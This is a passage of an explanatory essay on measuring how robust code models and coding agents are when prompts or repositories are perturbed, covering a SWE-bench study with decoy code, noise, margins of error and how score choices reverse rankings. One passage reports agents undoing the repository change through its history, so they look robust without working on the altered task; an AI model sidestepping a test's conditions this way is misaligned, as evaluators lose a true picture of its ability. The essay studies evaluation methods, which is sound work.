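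The study used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two collections of reported problems in open-source projects. Each task has a repository (a project's complete code), a description of the problem, and tests that a repair must pass. An agent's resolve rate is the share of runs in which its repair passes those tests, which corresponds to pass@1 in the simpler tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved all 54 tasks, so the clean resolve rates are high.

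Mahmud and colleagues wrote 14 transformations that change how Python code looks without changing what it does. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as renaming a local variable, or swapping the two branches of an if-statement and negating the condition. Others are deliberately odd, such as inserting a block that never runs or splitting a string into two parts that the program joins again. Two of the transformations add decoys, pieces of dead code containing a word from the problem description. An agent that searches the repository for that word will find the decoy as well as the real code.

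To build one altered repository, a program picks three of the 14 transformations at random and applies each to randomly chosen files, in 70% of the places where it fits. The chosen files always include those that the reference repair changes, so the agent can't avoid the altered code. In a typical task, the transformations affect about 7% of the lines.

Proving that rewritten code behaves identically is much harder for a repository than for a short function. Swapping the two sides of an addition is harmless for numbers, but it changes the order of the text when a program uses addition to join text. Mahmud and colleagues skipped changes they couldn't establish were safe. They then applied each transformation separately to three large projects and ran nearly 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same result as before. Tests can still miss rare cases.

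The study tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each in two scaffolds. The mini-SWE agent scaffold gives a single agent a command line and keeps everything it has done in one record. OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and can hand parts of the job to subagents. For every task, each combination of model and scaffold made 20 attempts on the original repository and one attempt on each of 20 altered versions, for a total of 17,280 runs.

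The table shows averages over the four models and the drops Mahmud and colleagues report for individual models. All drops are in percentage points.

| Benchmark and scaffold | Average clean resolve rate | Average drop | Drops of individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 1.34 | Qwen 0.2, Opus 1.8, MiniMax 2.7 |
| Verified, OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.88 | MiniMax 0.5, Qwen 5.5 |
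| Pro, mini-SWE agent | 76.35% | 1.88 | Opus 6.7 |
| Pro, OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 | Kimi 4.2 (the largest) |

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen is the most robust of the four models in one scaffold and the least robust in the other. MiniMax's ranking moves in the opposite direction. Changing the benchmark has a similar effect. In mini-SWE agent, Opus loses 1.8 points on Verified and 6.7 on Pro, the largest drop in the study, but in OpenCode it loses less on Pro than any other model. Mahmud and colleagues call this a jagged frontier and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and tasks.

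The experiment uses the same attack recipe to alter the repositories in all four rows, so the changes in ranking are not evidence that different attacks favour different models. The altered repositories still differ, because the recipe makes random choices and the model under test picks the words for the decoys. The changes in ranking do make it harder to compare attacks across papers. If one paper finds model A more robust and another finds model B more robust, the difference may come from the scaffold or the tasks, even if the attacks also differ.

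Most of the drops are small. The resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in six. No model in a given scaffold had a clear drop on both benchmarks. Some models with different ranks also had similar drops. The averages imply that Opus, the most robust model in OpenCode on Pro, lost at least 2 points there, while Kimi, the least robust, lost 4.2.

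Much of the effect comes from a few tasks. Three of the 26 Pro tasks account for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7 points. On Verified, MiniMax's solve rate in OpenCode rose 55 points after the rewriting on one task from the plotting library seaborn. Without that task, MiniMax's average drop on the remaining 27 would be about 2.6 points instead of 0.5, almost the same as its 2.7 in mini-SWE agent. Qwen's solve rate in mini-SWE agent rose 35 points on the same task, and without it Qwen's average drop would be about 1.5 points instead of 0.2.

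MiniMax's apparent improvement in OpenCode depends largely on one task, whereas Qwen's 5.5-point loss in OpenCode is too large to depend on a single task. The published confidence intervals don't account for this problem, because they show how much the averages would vary if the agents tried the same tasks again, not if different tasks were selected.

In an appendix, Mahmud and colleagues instead rank the models by resolve rate, as an ordinary leaderboard would. In three of the four rows, the order is the same before and after the rewriting. In the fourth, OpenCode on Pro, only MiniMax and Qwen change places, and they were 0.2 points apart before the rewriting.

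Ranking by cost would give yet another order. On Verified, even successful repairs cost more after the rewriting in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. The increase ranged from 4.0% for Opus in mini-SWE agent to 22.9% for MiniMax in OpenCode. The latter had one of the smallest drops in resolve rate, so it seems to have kept its results partly by doing more work. On Pro, the cost of successful repairs rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE agent.

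Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 of the runs closely. In one, Opus searched for a word from the problem description and was misled by decoys. In another, Kimi attributed a failing test to a piece of text that the rewriting had split, and submitted a faulty repair without investigating further. MiniMax looked through the history of one altered repository, found that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and undid that change before starting the repair.

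An agent that restores the original code is no longer working on the perturbed task, so it will look robust even if the model would have handled the altered code badly. Agents did this often enough in early trials that Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys. A user might reasonably count recovering the original code as robustness, but it would help less in a project that had always been written in the altered style, because there would be no cleaner version to restore.

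### Counting the changes in the same way

The 63% from *Brittlebench* counts whole rankings, so it isn't directly comparable with the much lower figures from the other studies. The more models a ranking contains, the more chances there are for some pair to swap. Counting pairs of models makes the studies more comparable. In the table below, each pair counts once for every perturbation (or group of perturbations) or, for the repair tasks, once for every combination of scaffold and benchmark. A reversal means that the model with the higher clean accuracy has the lower attacked accuracy.

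| Study and tasks | Comparisons of two models | Reversals by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HumanEval | 100 | 7 |
| Romanou and colleagues, average of six multiple-choice tests | 225 | 6 |
| Romanou and colleagues, HumanEval | 3 | 0 |
| Mahmud and colleagues, repository repairs | 24 | 1 |

These numbers depend on which models the researchers chose. The five models on HumanEval range from 8% to 68% in clean accuracy, so only a very damaging perturbation could lift the last above the first. All seven reversals involve the one pair that started almost level. If the researchers had picked five models within two points of each other, as models at the top of a leaderboard often are, the same perturbations could have produced many more reversals. The gap between two models can also change a lot without changing their order. Removing the examples cut DeepSeek's lead over Llama 3.1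 from 10.4 points to 1.4.

The studies also use different kinds of perturbation. A typo in a request tests how a model reads instructions, while a decoy in a repository tests how an agent navigates the code. The number of attempts ranges from one per prompt in *Brittlebench* to 20 per task in each condition in the repair study. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and the newest appear only in the repair study, which uses the same attack throughout. Measuring how often a change of attack alone changes the ranking of recent coding agents would require testing them against several attacks on the same tasks in the same scaffold, and none of these studies does that.

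## How much of the disagreement is noise or faulty measurement?

Two equally robust models will rarely lose the same number of points under an attack. One ranks higher by chance, and the next attack may reverse the order. Many of the reported reversals are small enough to be explained by chance. The large ones are not, but they may come from faulty measurement. Testing software that mishandles a model's answers, or a perturbation that alters the task, can lower a robust model's score by 20 points.

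### Tasks, versions and runs

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks its makers might have chosen. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model always repeats its answers exactly, the second isn't reliably better, because the number of right answers typically varies by about five from one set of 100 questions to another.

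Chance also affects the results of random attacks. The typo generator in *ReCode* could have changed different letters, and some typos do more harm than others.

The model's output varies too. A model that solves a task in 80% of its runs will fail one in five reruns of the same prompt. If a test compares one run before the attack with one after it, such a failure can look like an effect of the attack. Agents can vary even more, since an early choice affects every later step. Mahmud and colleagues describe a task from the forum software NodeBB with contradictory instructions. Fixing the problem breaks an existing test, but the instructions forbid changing the tests. Three agents went back and forth between patching and debugging. In one successful run, the agent met the same failing test and left its repair as it was.

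Researchers can make a model always give its most probable answer, as Fang and colleagues did with the 13 models. This mostly hides the variation rather than removing it, because a trivial change to the prompt can still switch the model between two answers that are almost equally probable.

How much each source of noise contributes depends on the comparison. *CRUXEval* (2024), which introduced an 800-example benchmark on reasoning about code, estimates that the choice of tasks adds about 1.5 points of noise per model and sampling answers adds about 0.2. Sida Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that variation between answers usually matters more than the choice of tasks. This is partly because hard tasks lower both models' scores, so much of the task noise cancels in the difference. On a vulnerability-detection test with 200 pairs of functions, *A Function-Level Vulnerability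 Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports that three-point differences between models are within the noise from sampling variation alone.

### The margin of error on a drop

A drop compares two runs on the same tasks, and its margin of error should take advantage of that. For each task, let $d_i=a_i-b_i$. This is 1 if the model loses the task under attack, −1 if it gains the task, and 0 if nothing changes. The drop $D$ is the average of the $d_i$. If $\ell$ is the share of tasks lost and $g$ the share gained, then $D=\ell-g$. Since $d_i^2$ is 1 whenever the outcome changes, the variance of $d_i$ is $\ell+g-D^2$, and the standard error of the drop (its typical chance variation) is

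$$\text{SE}(D)=\sqrt{\frac{\ell+g-D^2}{N}}.$$

When two scores come from the same tasks, the uncertainty in their difference comes mostly from the tasks whose outcome changed. MBPP Plus has 378 tasks. If the outcome changes on 6% of them, or about 23, and gains and losses nearly balance, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.06/378}$, or 1.26 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would give a margin of about 6 points at 75% accuracy.

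The 6% is an assumption, because Fang and colleagues publish each model's total but not its gains and losses. The margin would be 1.7 points if 3% of outcomes changed, and 3.5 points if 12% changed.

The missing counts of tasks lost and gained matter a great deal when the drop is small. A drop of 2.4 points is nine tasks, which could mean that a model lost 16 tasks and gained 7, or that it lost 9 and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time, while a split of 9 to 0 in either direction would occur only 0.4% of the time.

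Some of the published scores also appear to be averages of several runs. Codestral's 60.7%, for example, falls between the percentages for 229 tasks (60.6%) and 230 tasks (60.8%). Averaging would narrow the margins somewhat, but it can't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### Which reversals survive?

For nine of the 13 models, no attack changed the score by more than 2.4 points. These changes are within the 2.5-point margin, so the experiment cannot establish that any of the nine became better or worse.

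Ranking the nine models against one another is even harder, because the difference between two models' drops contains the noise of both. If the two models' changes are independent, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to about 3.5 points. The largest gap between any two models' drops is 2.9 points under capitals, 1.7 under labels and 3.2 under verbose instructions. These gaps are all smaller than the margin, so none of the attacks separates any two of the models by drop.

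GPT-4.1 comes closest to showing a real change. It scores 3.2 points lower with verbose instructions than with capitals, which exceeds the smaller margin of 2.5 points for comparisons within one model. But nine models and three pairs of attacks give 27 such comparisons, and the probability that at least one would show a difference this large by luck alone is up to about one in four.

Much of the low rank correlation therefore comes from ordering models that are indistinguishable in this experiment. Among the nine alone, Spearman's coefficient between the rankings by drop is 0.74 for capitals and labels, −0.13 for capitals and verbose instructions, and −0.07 for labels and verbose instructions. Even the 0.74 is weak evidence of agreement, because each model's drops are all measured from the same clean score and all look larger if the original wording happened to suit that model. Even if scores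 on the original and altered wordings differed only by luck, this shared starting point would produce a correlation of about 0.5.

The two large reversals by drop are bigger than the margin of error. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct loses 35.2 points less than deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 under capitals and 20.9 points more under verbose instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct loses 23.7 points less than the same deepseek model under capitals and 21.8 more under verbose instructions. The published scores limit how many outcomes can have changed. Even at that limit, and with the two models' errors combining in the worst possible way, the 95% margin on each difference is below 19 points, which is smaller than any of the four differences.

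Sida Wang's rule of thumb gives a way to test reversals by attacked accuracy. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is close to that of one model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy and $N$ is the number of problems. At 75% accuracy on MBPP Plus, this gives a margin of about 4.4 points. Five of the six reversals from the 13-model experiment exceed this margin. The exception is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct against DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct, where Qwen leads by only 3.7 points under capitals and 2.9 under labels.

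HumanEval has 164 tasks, which makes its margins of error wider. For two models near 50% accuracy, Wang estimates that a difference must reach about 8 points to be significant in a paired comparison with one answer per task. Averaging many answers per task lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. In the five-model HumanEval experiment, all seven reversals by accuracy fall below both thresholds, since CodeGen never beat CodeLlama by more than 1.3 points.

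The results in *Brittlebench* clearly support only one half of the reversal between Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3. With added context, Qwen loses 12.1 points more than Llama. With characters added around the prompt, Qwen loses 4.3 points less, but that difference could be noise. If each model gave one answer to one altered version of each task, the margin of error would be about 6 points, even if every changed outcome went from pass to fail. *Brittlebench* averages over several perturbations in each group, which narrows that margin by an unknown amount.

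### Repeat a variant or draw a new one?

More runs reduce the noise, but agents are expensive to run, so how researchers allocate the runs matters. Mahmud and colleagues made 20 runs per repository, each on a different altered version. They could instead have made five runs on each of four versions.

To compare these plans, let $p_V$ be the chance that an agent solves variant $V$ of a task. Some variants are harder than others, so $p_V$ has a variance, $\sigma^2$. On a given variant, a single run succeeds or fails with variance $p_V(1-p_V)$, and $\nu$ is the average of this over variants. If the agent runs $K$ times on one variant, the average result has variance $\sigma^2+\nu/K$. Repeats average out the agent's luck but not the luck of having drawn that variant. Averaging over $N$ variants divides everything by $N$, and with $R=NK$ runs in total,

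$$\text{Var}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{\nu}{K}\right)=\frac{K\sigma^2+\nu}{R}.$$

For a fixed $R$, the variance grows with $K$ unless all variants are equally hard. The best plan is therefore one run per variant.

Suppose an agent solves half the variants of a task 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Then the variance in solve rate between variants is $\sigma^2=0.04$, and the average variance between runs on the same variant is $\nu=0.17$. One run on each of 20 variants gives a standard error of 10.2 points. Five runs on each of four variants give 13.6 points, and 20 runs on a single variant give 22.

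With one run per variant ($K=1$), however, the variance depends only on the average success rate, so a researcher cannot tell whether some variants are much harder than others or the agent is erratic on all of them. Finding out which rewrites are dangerous requires repeated runs. For predicting results on other tasks, by the same reasoning, adding new tasks is better than running the old ones more times.

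### What six intervals out of 16 imply for a ranking

Even with 20 runs in each condition, the estimated drop for a single task is very uncertain. When an agent solves a task in all 40 runs, the 95% interval for the drop still extends 16 percentage points either side of zero. Mahmud and colleagues calculated 432 such intervals, and only 14 exclude zero. At a 5% error rate, about 22 could do so by chance. The largest drops may therefore be partly due to chance, and would probably be smaller if the experiment were repeated.

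Averages over tasks are more reliable. If the rewriting had no effect, about one of the 16 intervals for model, scaffold and benchmark should exclude zero, but six do. Chance is unlikely to explain all six.

An interval that excludes zero is evidence that a model lost accuracy, but ranking two models requires evidence that one lost more than the other. Mahmud and colleagues publish no interval for the difference between two models' drops. Such an interval would have a margin of error about 1.4 times that of a single drop. Ten of the 16 drops are not clearly different from zero, so much of the order within each scaffold is uncertain.

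The broader claim, that the ranking depends on the scaffold, can have stronger support than either ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen loses 2.5 points less than MiniMax in mini-SWE agent and 5 points more in OpenCode. Either gap might be due to chance, but the two differ by 7.5 points. The margin of error for that difference would be about twice that of a single drop in score, because it combines four drops. Testing the difference would address the claim directly, at least for the 28 tasks in the study.

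### A model that solved four tasks

With labelled prompts, deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 solved only four of 378 tasks (1.1%), compared with about 244 without the labels. That difference is too large to be luck. The model is also unlikely to have trouble with labels in general, because it scored 63.8% with the verbose prompt, which includes the label "Function Requirement:". Either the labelled prompts led it to write unusually bad programs, or the software failed to find the programs in its answers.

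Chat models often surround their code with explanations, and the testing software has to extract the program. EvalPlus, the project behind MBPP Plus, warns that ordinary language or incomplete extra code in a model's output may prevent it from compiling, and provides a tool to clean it up. Its software accepts either a complete program or only the body of the function. A body submitted as a complete program will fail even if its logic is correct. Fang and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a long introduction could leave too little room for the code.

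A wrong chat template is another possible cause, but at most it could explain why the model was so sensitive to the layout. The template is the set of markers that show where the user's request ends and the model's answer should begin. Without the right markers, a model may treat the prompt as a document to continue, and a natural continuation of a page with the headings "Task:" and "Test Case:" is another task. However, a wrong template would presumably have affected the original prompts too, and the model did well on those.

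Fang and colleagues do not examine the cause, but they have released their code. Rerunning this one model and counting answers that aren't valid Python separately from programs that run but return wrong values could narrow down the cause.

Failed extractions might also have lowered the scores that make up the central reversal, including the deepseek model's 29.1% under capitals and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's 54.5% under verbose instructions, which could well produce longer answers. Failed extraction can even create an apparent gain. If the software missed some of Codestral's programs on the original prompts and the labels made its answers tidier, its score would rise without any improvement in the code. A large drop can be statistically significant and still be an artefact, because the same extraction fault recurs across tasks.

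Whether a failed extraction should count against a model depends on how the model is used. A programmer who copies code out of a chat window would hardly notice the problem, but an automatic system that runs whatever it receives would break.

### Perturbations that change the task

MBPP task 472 illustrates how the verbose prompt's instruction to handle "all edge cases" might lower a model's score. The task is to check whether a list of numbers forms a run of consecutive integers. The solution by o3-mini returns False for an empty list, but the task description doesn't mention empty lists, and another programmer might reasonably raise an error. MBPP Plus has 35 times as many tests as the original MBPP, so it is more likely to include inputs where such choices matter.

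Extra checks could explain some of the 21.7 points that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lost. But the instruction doesn't always cause a large loss, since nine other models lost almost nothing.

In the agent study, Mahmud and colleagues tested their transformations only one at a time. They reasoned that a sequence of safe changes is also safe, and did not rerun the tests on every altered repository.

Someone has to read altered English prompts to check them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *NLPerturbator* (this is not the Chen who introduced HumanEval). They first asked programmers and researchers which of 25 kinds of variation occur in real requests. Most of the 52 respondents with relevant experience accepted 18 and rejected the rest, including random character replacement. The team then used software to apply those 18 and three combinations to every task in HumanEval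 and to 427 from MBPP, producing about 12,400 prompts. Two members of the team read all of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Share of altered prompts that passed | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change made, all kinds | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Intended change made, rephrased sentences | 51.2% | 80.8% |
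| Natural wording, all kinds | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Natural wording, synonyms | 21.3% | 41.2% |

In the survey, 96.2% of respondents agreed that people use synonyms in real requests, but the software chose bad ones. An automatic synonym attack may therefore be a poor test of how well a model handles synonyms.

Chen and colleagues corrected the prompts that failed either check and then tested six open models from 2022 and 2023. Performance still fell by 4.8% to 6.1% on average, so bad perturbations do not fully explain the drop. In one case, StarCoder ignored the instruction to count characters "regardless of case" after the word "it" was repeated, although a human reader would understand the request the same way.

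Neither check directly tested whether the meaning stayed the same. One of their examples changes "if numbers are sorted in ascending order" to "if numbers sort in ascending order". The software made the intended change from passive to active, but it is no longer clear that the task is to check whether a list is already in order.

Errors of this kind affect rankings even when they affect every model equally. Suppose one altered prompt in ten has become impossible to solve and the alterations have no other effect on the models. A model with a clean accuracy of 80% will drop 8 points, and one with 40% will drop 4. The weaker model looks twice as robust when the drop is measured in points, although both models lose 10% of their clean accuracy.

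Incorrect labels can cause similar problems in other code benchmarks. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) uses software to estimate how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input. In samples of 125 programs each, the software's labels matched human judgement for 84% of programs on running time and 82% on memory. Chambon and colleagues considered this error rate large enough to measure how much it could affect comparisons between models. They also report how often the software produces no label separately from how often it produces a wrong one, which would have been a useful distinction for the 1.1% score.

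Measurement errors may also affect some models more than others. If a perturbation changes the task a prompt describes, a model that correctly follows the new prompt will fail the original tests, while a model that reproduces a memorized solution to the original exercise may pass.

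## Can the choice of score reverse a ranking under the same attack?

The choice of score can reverse a ranking under the same attack, even without noise or faults in the testing software. Suppose an attack lowers model A's accuracy from 80% to 64% and model B's from 50% to 38%. B is more robust if the score is the absolute drop (12 points against 16), but A is more robust if the score is the relative drop (20% against 24%) or the accuracy under attack.

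### Different starting points

The absolute drop equals clean accuracy multiplied by the relative drop. A's clean accuracy is 1.6 times B's, so B has the smaller absolute drop unless its relative drop is more than 1.6 times A's.

Relative drop has a problem of its own. A fall from 80% to 10% is a relative drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 10% to 80% is one of −700%, so a few large gains can swamp an average. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, propose replacing it with Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

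$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{after}}}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{before}}}$$

This score gives a rise from one value to another the same size as the fall back. It is computed for each question and then averaged, but applying it directly to the totals above gives −0.36 for A and −0.24 for B. By this score, B is again the more robust model.

The same reversal occurs with real models. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, tested small open models on HumanEval prompts altered with a mixture of typos, changed words and rewritten sentences. The share of tasks solved fell from 49.4% to 20.2% for DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B) and from 14.3% to 4.7% for CodeGen-2B. DeepSeek-Coder lost three times as many points (29.2 against 9.6), but its relative drop was smaller (59% against 67%) and it solved about four times as many tasks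 under attack.

That study mainly tested whether further training on altered prompts makes models more robust. The table compares this training with the same training on unaltered prompts, averaged over six models (one of them CodeLlama at a second numerical precision).

| Further training on | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Drop | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prompts | 30.9% | 26.3% | 4.6 | 12.8% |
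| Altered prompts | 29.9% | 26.8% | 3.1 | 8.2% |

The relative drop shrinks by about a third, but the drop in points shrinks by only 1.5. Of that, 1.0 comes from lower clean accuracy and 0.5 from the models solving more of the altered tasks. For StarCoderBase-1B, training on altered prompts reduced the relative drop from 16.0% to 12.4%, even though the model solved slightly fewer of both the clean and the altered tasks.

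Liu and colleagues also trained separate copies of StarCoderBase-1B on each type of alteration. On prompts with rewritten sentences, the copy trained on changed words has the smallest relative drop of the five trained copies (1.8%), and the copy trained on unaltered prompts has the largest (11.3%). Yet the copy trained on unaltered prompts solves more of these prompts, 18.9% compared with 16.8%. The difference is about three tasks in 161 and could easily be chance, but it shows that a smaller relative drop does not necessarily mean more working programs.

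Rankings can also differ when a model's accuracy rises under attack. Liu and colleagues treat a model as robust if its accuracy changes little in either direction, so a gain counts against it. In the 13-model experiment, Codestral's score rose under all three rewrites, so it ranked first each time by drop but eleventh by the size of the change in either direction.

### Lost tasks and gained tasks

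Attack success rate doesn't avoid the problem of different starting points, because it counts only the tasks that a model solved before the attack, and those differ between models. Suppose A solves 80 of 100 tasks and B solves 50, all of which A also solves. The attack makes each model fail five of the 50 shared tasks. A also fails 12 of the 30 harder tasks that only A had solved. A's attack success rate is 17/80, or 21%, and B's is 5/50, or 10%. B looks twice as robust, although both models still solve 45 of the shared tasks and B couldn't solve the other 30 even before the attack.

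*Back in Black* (2021), which compares attacks on image classifiers, warns against comparing success rates directly and defines each classifier's rate over the images it identifies correctly. Comparing code models only on tasks that all the models solve before the attack would fix the problem in the example above, but it would also discard the harder tasks, where the models may differ most.

When a model samples its answers, the attack success rate is above zero even without an attack. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 88.6% for HumanEval prompts run ten times each with their original wording. Three quarters of the prompts passed all ten times, 3.7% never passed, and the remaining 21% passed only some of the time. If a researcher took one of those runs as "before" and another as "after", the attack success rate would be between 2% and 6%. The drop in pass rate would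 be zero on average, because prompts that changed from fail to pass would offset those that changed from pass to fail.

The same offsetting can hide real effects. Ackerman and colleagues tested seven models on questions and statements altered with typos, changed capitals and paraphrases. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Flan-T5-XXL scored 13% both before and after the alterations, so its drop was zero. But their measure that counts changes in either direction was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model did better on some questions and worse on others.

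*ReCode*'s Robust Relative score is meant to reveal such instability by counting changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct, but it produces a strange ranking. These are three of the nine models that *ReCode* tested on HumanEval with altered docstrings.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust Pass (higher is better) | Robust Drop (lower is better) | Robust Relative (lower is better) |
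|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 23.2% | 12.2% | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 12.2% | 3.7% | 70.0% | 11.0% |

Each model is the best of the nine on one of the three robustness scores. The larger CodeGen leads the smaller one on Robust Pass by a single task, so that lead means little. GPT-J has a larger lead on Robust Relative, but it solved only 20 tasks in their unaltered form and failed at least 14 of those under some alteration. A model that failed every version of every task would have a Robust Relative of zero, the best possible score.

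Robust Pass and Robust Relative rank the nine models in almost exactly opposite orders (Spearman's coefficient is −0.95), even though both scores are computed from the same answers to the same prompts. Robust Relative mostly ranks these models from lowest clean accuracy to highest, with a coefficient of −0.97 between the score and clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues noticed that larger models tend to have a higher Robust Relative and suggested that these models may be overfitting. A simpler explanation also fits the data. A model that solves almost no tasks has few successes to lose and, if it is far from solving most of them, few to gain.

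### Average and worst case

Take two models, C and D, that both solve 100 tasks as originally worded, and test them on five altered versions of each task. C fails 10 tasks on each version, a different 10 each time. D fails the same 15 tasks every time. C's accuracy drops by 10 points on average and D's by 15, so C ranks higher by that score. But C fails 50 different tasks at least once, so its worst-case accuracy is 50%, while D's is 85%.

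These are the two extremes. For $m$ versions and an average attacked accuracy of $\bar a$,

$$1-m(1-\bar a)\;\le\;\text{worst-case accuracy}\;\le\;\bar a,$$

with zero as the floor if the left side is negative. C is at the lower limit because its failures never overlap, and D is at the upper limit because they always do. At an average of 80%, five versions are enough for the worst-case accuracy to lie anywhere from 0% to 80%.

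C is the better choice for a programmer who can reword a request that didn't work, since it solves every task in at least four of the five wordings. D is safer if an attacker picks the wording. For security research, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends assuming that the attacker chooses, and scoring each example by the model's worst result under any attack.

Sampling complicates this advice. If a model solves a task with probability 0.9 whatever the wording, it passes all five independently sampled versions with probability $0.9^5$, or 0.59. On a benchmark of such tasks, its expected clean accuracy is 90%, its worst-case accuracy is 59% and its Robust Drop is 34%, although the alterations had no effect. Another model that always solves the same 80% of tasks would have a worst-case accuracy of 80% and a Robust Drop of zero. It would rank higher on both robustness scores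 because its answers are more predictable, even though the wording affects neither model.

How far the worst-case score falls depends on how random failures are spread across prompts. In *PromptResponse*, 75% of the prompts passed all ten runs. Only about 30% would have done so if every prompt had the same 88.6% chance of success, but most of the failures came from a minority of prompts. A worst-case score over ten altered versions should therefore be compared with 75%, because comparing it with 88.6% would attribute failures to the alterations that occur without them.

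Coding agents are even less predictable. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports results for agents that tried each task three times, with no perturbation. The share of tasks they solved all three times was often only a half or a third of the share they solved at least once. A worst-case ranking of such agents could therefore largely reflect how consistent they are between runs.

Even this kind of consistency depends on the choice of score. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark on building web pages, compares the average score of one attempt with the worst of four attempts at the same task. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview fell from 66.96 to 53.56, and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct fell from 39.95 to 27.78. *WebCompass* calls Gemini more consistent because it kept 80% of its score, while Qwen kept 69.5%. But Gemini lost more points (13.4 against 12.2), just as A lost more than B.

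### Does robustness simply follow performance?

If better models were also more robust, most of these disagreements would hardly matter, because clean accuracy would already give the right order. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue for something close to this in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They claim that models become robust on a task once they have mastered it, and that robustness depends much more on the task's difficulty than on the model.

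They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) to answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They ran each example in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the text and two sampling temperatures (settings for how random the output is). A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 answers were the same. Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

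High accuracy alone would produce some consistency. On IMDB, if every answer were an independent draw, models with 95% to 97% accuracy would give the same answer in all 24 configurations on 33% to 54% of examples. They actually did so on 81% to 94%, which means they failed repeatedly on the same few reviews. This is good evidence against random brittleness, but the chance baseline is easy to exceed because it treats every review as equally hard. Any dataset with some obvious reviews and some ambiguous ones would produce more agreement than that.

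The 92.4% also mostly reflects differences between datasets, such as models being more consistent on film reviews than on graduate science. Average accuracy ranges from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, and about 87% of the variance in accuracy lies between datasets. Ranking models requires a comparison within one dataset, where accuracy and robustness agree less closely. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. With 100 examples, a 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

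Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also cite results from ToRR, an earlier benchmark on reading tables, and list the scores of 14 models on two of its datasets. On the easier dataset, where most models score 80% or more, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98. On the harder one, FinQA, it is −0.11. The most robust model on FinQA is Llama 3.1 8B, with a robustness score of 0.63 and an accuracy of 4%. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.61.

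ToRR takes the gap between a model's best and worst result on each example, averages the gaps and subtracts the average from 1. A model that always fails has no gap, so it scores a perfect 1. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for cloud infrastructure code, applies the same formula to repeated attempts and states that always failing counts as perfectly consistent. In its results, more accurate models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet still tended to be more consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and o3 varied more from one attempt to the next.

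If a model solves a task with probability $p$, the outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when $p$ is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. Better models can therefore look more or less robust depending on how hard the test is. The results of Ackerman and colleagues fit this well. The more accurate models changed more under perturbation on PopQA, where accuracy ran from 13% to 39%, but mostly changed less on BoolQ, where it ran from 81% to 97%.

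None of the six main datasets involves writing code, and the measure would need to change before it could be used for that task. Correct programs can differ so much that requiring identical outputs would make nearly every code model look brittle. Requiring all the programs to pass the tests gives worst-case accuracy, which cannot exceed average accuracy and is therefore mathematically tied to performance. Requiring all the test results to agree, whether pass or fail, would give a high score to a model that consistently fails.

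Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out closed models because of cost, and they say their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks or to models that use tools. Romanou and colleagues included commercial models in *Brittlebench* and found that performance still varied with the prompt across model sizes and reasoning settings. For code, *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) tested six models in Java, C++ and JavaScript and found that larger models were sometimes more brittle than smaller ones. Size is only a rough stand-in for performance, so this is weaker evidence against the claim than a comparison at equal accuracy would be.

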